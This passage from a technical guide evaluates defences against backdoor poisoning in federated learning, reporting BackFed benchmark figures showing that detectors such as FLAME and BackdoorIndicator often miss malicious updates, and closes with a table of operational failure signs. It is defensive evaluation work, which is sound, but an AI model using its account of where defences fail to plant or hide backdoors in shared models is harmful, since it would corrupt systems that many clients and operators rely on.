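BackFed covers backdoors, with 14 attacks and 17 defences for images and text. It measures the quantities in the earlier table, although accuracy under attack is not a headline result. It also measures the share of flags that are correct and the number of rounds a backdoor survives. In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten of 100 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round. The table shows results for four of the six detectors, in per cent. The first three columns are for a fixed trigger.

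| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Flags that are correct | Backdoor success, fixed trigger | Backdoor success, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | – | 58.2 | 100 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 4.1 | 84.2 | 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 10.7 | 81.6 | 100 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 | 100 |

In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of participants were malicious on average, so flagging participants at random would have been right about 15% of the time. FLAME and BackdoorIndicator were right less often than that, and the backdoor succeeded more often with them than with plain averaging, probably because they removed honest updates that would have diluted it.

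BackdoorIndicator, which adds a test task to the global model and checks how the returned models perform on it, caught more than 93% of malicious updates under the other four attacks. But it also flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without attackers, so its detection rate alone doesn't show that it can tell malicious updates from honest ones.

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum, the method that looks best, the number of malicious updates in each round. It flagged exactly that number, so its first two figures are equal and it had no false alarms in attack-free rounds. Even with this information, which no operator has, Multi-Krum caught only 26% of malicious updates when the attack used a fixed trigger and the data were handwritten characters grouped by writer.

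The clean-accuracy results also rule out some apparently strong defences. A rule called Robust Learning Rate, which reverses parameter changes that too few clients agree on, kept four of the five backdoors at or below 0.3% on the handwritten characters. But its accuracy in training without attackers was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging, so the backdoors may have failed because the model learned little of anything.

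BackFed's attackers do not know the server's rule, so these results may still overstate how well the defences work. Its server also has access to every individual update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

Neither framework simulates a hierarchy. The "hierarchical pipeline" in ByzFL's paper refers to preparing updates before combining them on one server. A tester can still use ByzFL's attacks and aggregation rules in a simulated tree, because they work on ordinary arrays of numbers without the rest of the framework. FLPoison, the benchmark in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), also provides more than 32 attacks and defences.

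### Signs of failure in operation

Once the system is running, nobody knows for certain which clients are malicious, so the operator can no longer calculate missed detections. A test client can partly make up for this by occasionally sending a known bad update, which the aggregator should flag and must leave out of the average even if it fails to flag it. Otherwise the operator has to rely on indirect signs, most of which have innocent explanations as well as malicious ones.

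| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The same clients receive flags in most rounds | Unusual but honest data, or persistent attackers | Review the clients' data and equipment |
| One aggregator suddenly drops many more updates | An attack on its group, or a change in local data | Compare with the group's trial period |
| All aggregators drop more updates at once | A threshold that no longer suits the stage of training, or a software change | Look at update lengths and recent releases |
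| An aggregator drops the same number every round | A rule that always excludes a fixed share | Run it on honest updates only |
| An aggregator never flags anyone | A loose threshold or a disabled filter | Send the known bad update |
| Accuracy falls for one class or region only | Exclusion of the clients with that data, or a targeted attack | Restore the excluded clients in a test copy |
| Ordinary accuracy is normal, but inputs with a shared feature get the same wrong answer | A backdoor | Add the feature to clean inputs and test them |
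| Accuracy rises and then collapses | A missed untargeted attack, or invalid numbers | Check for non-finite entries and very long updates |
| Training stalls while updates keep arriving | Too many exclusions, or too much weight on groups that barely change the model | Inspect the groups' weights |
| A group reports more examples than its clients could hold | Exaggerated counts, or clients reporting to two aggregators | Compare client lists between aggregators |
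| Attacks return soon after each exclusion | Attackers rejoining under new identities, or exclusion of the wrong clients | Check when the newest clients joined |
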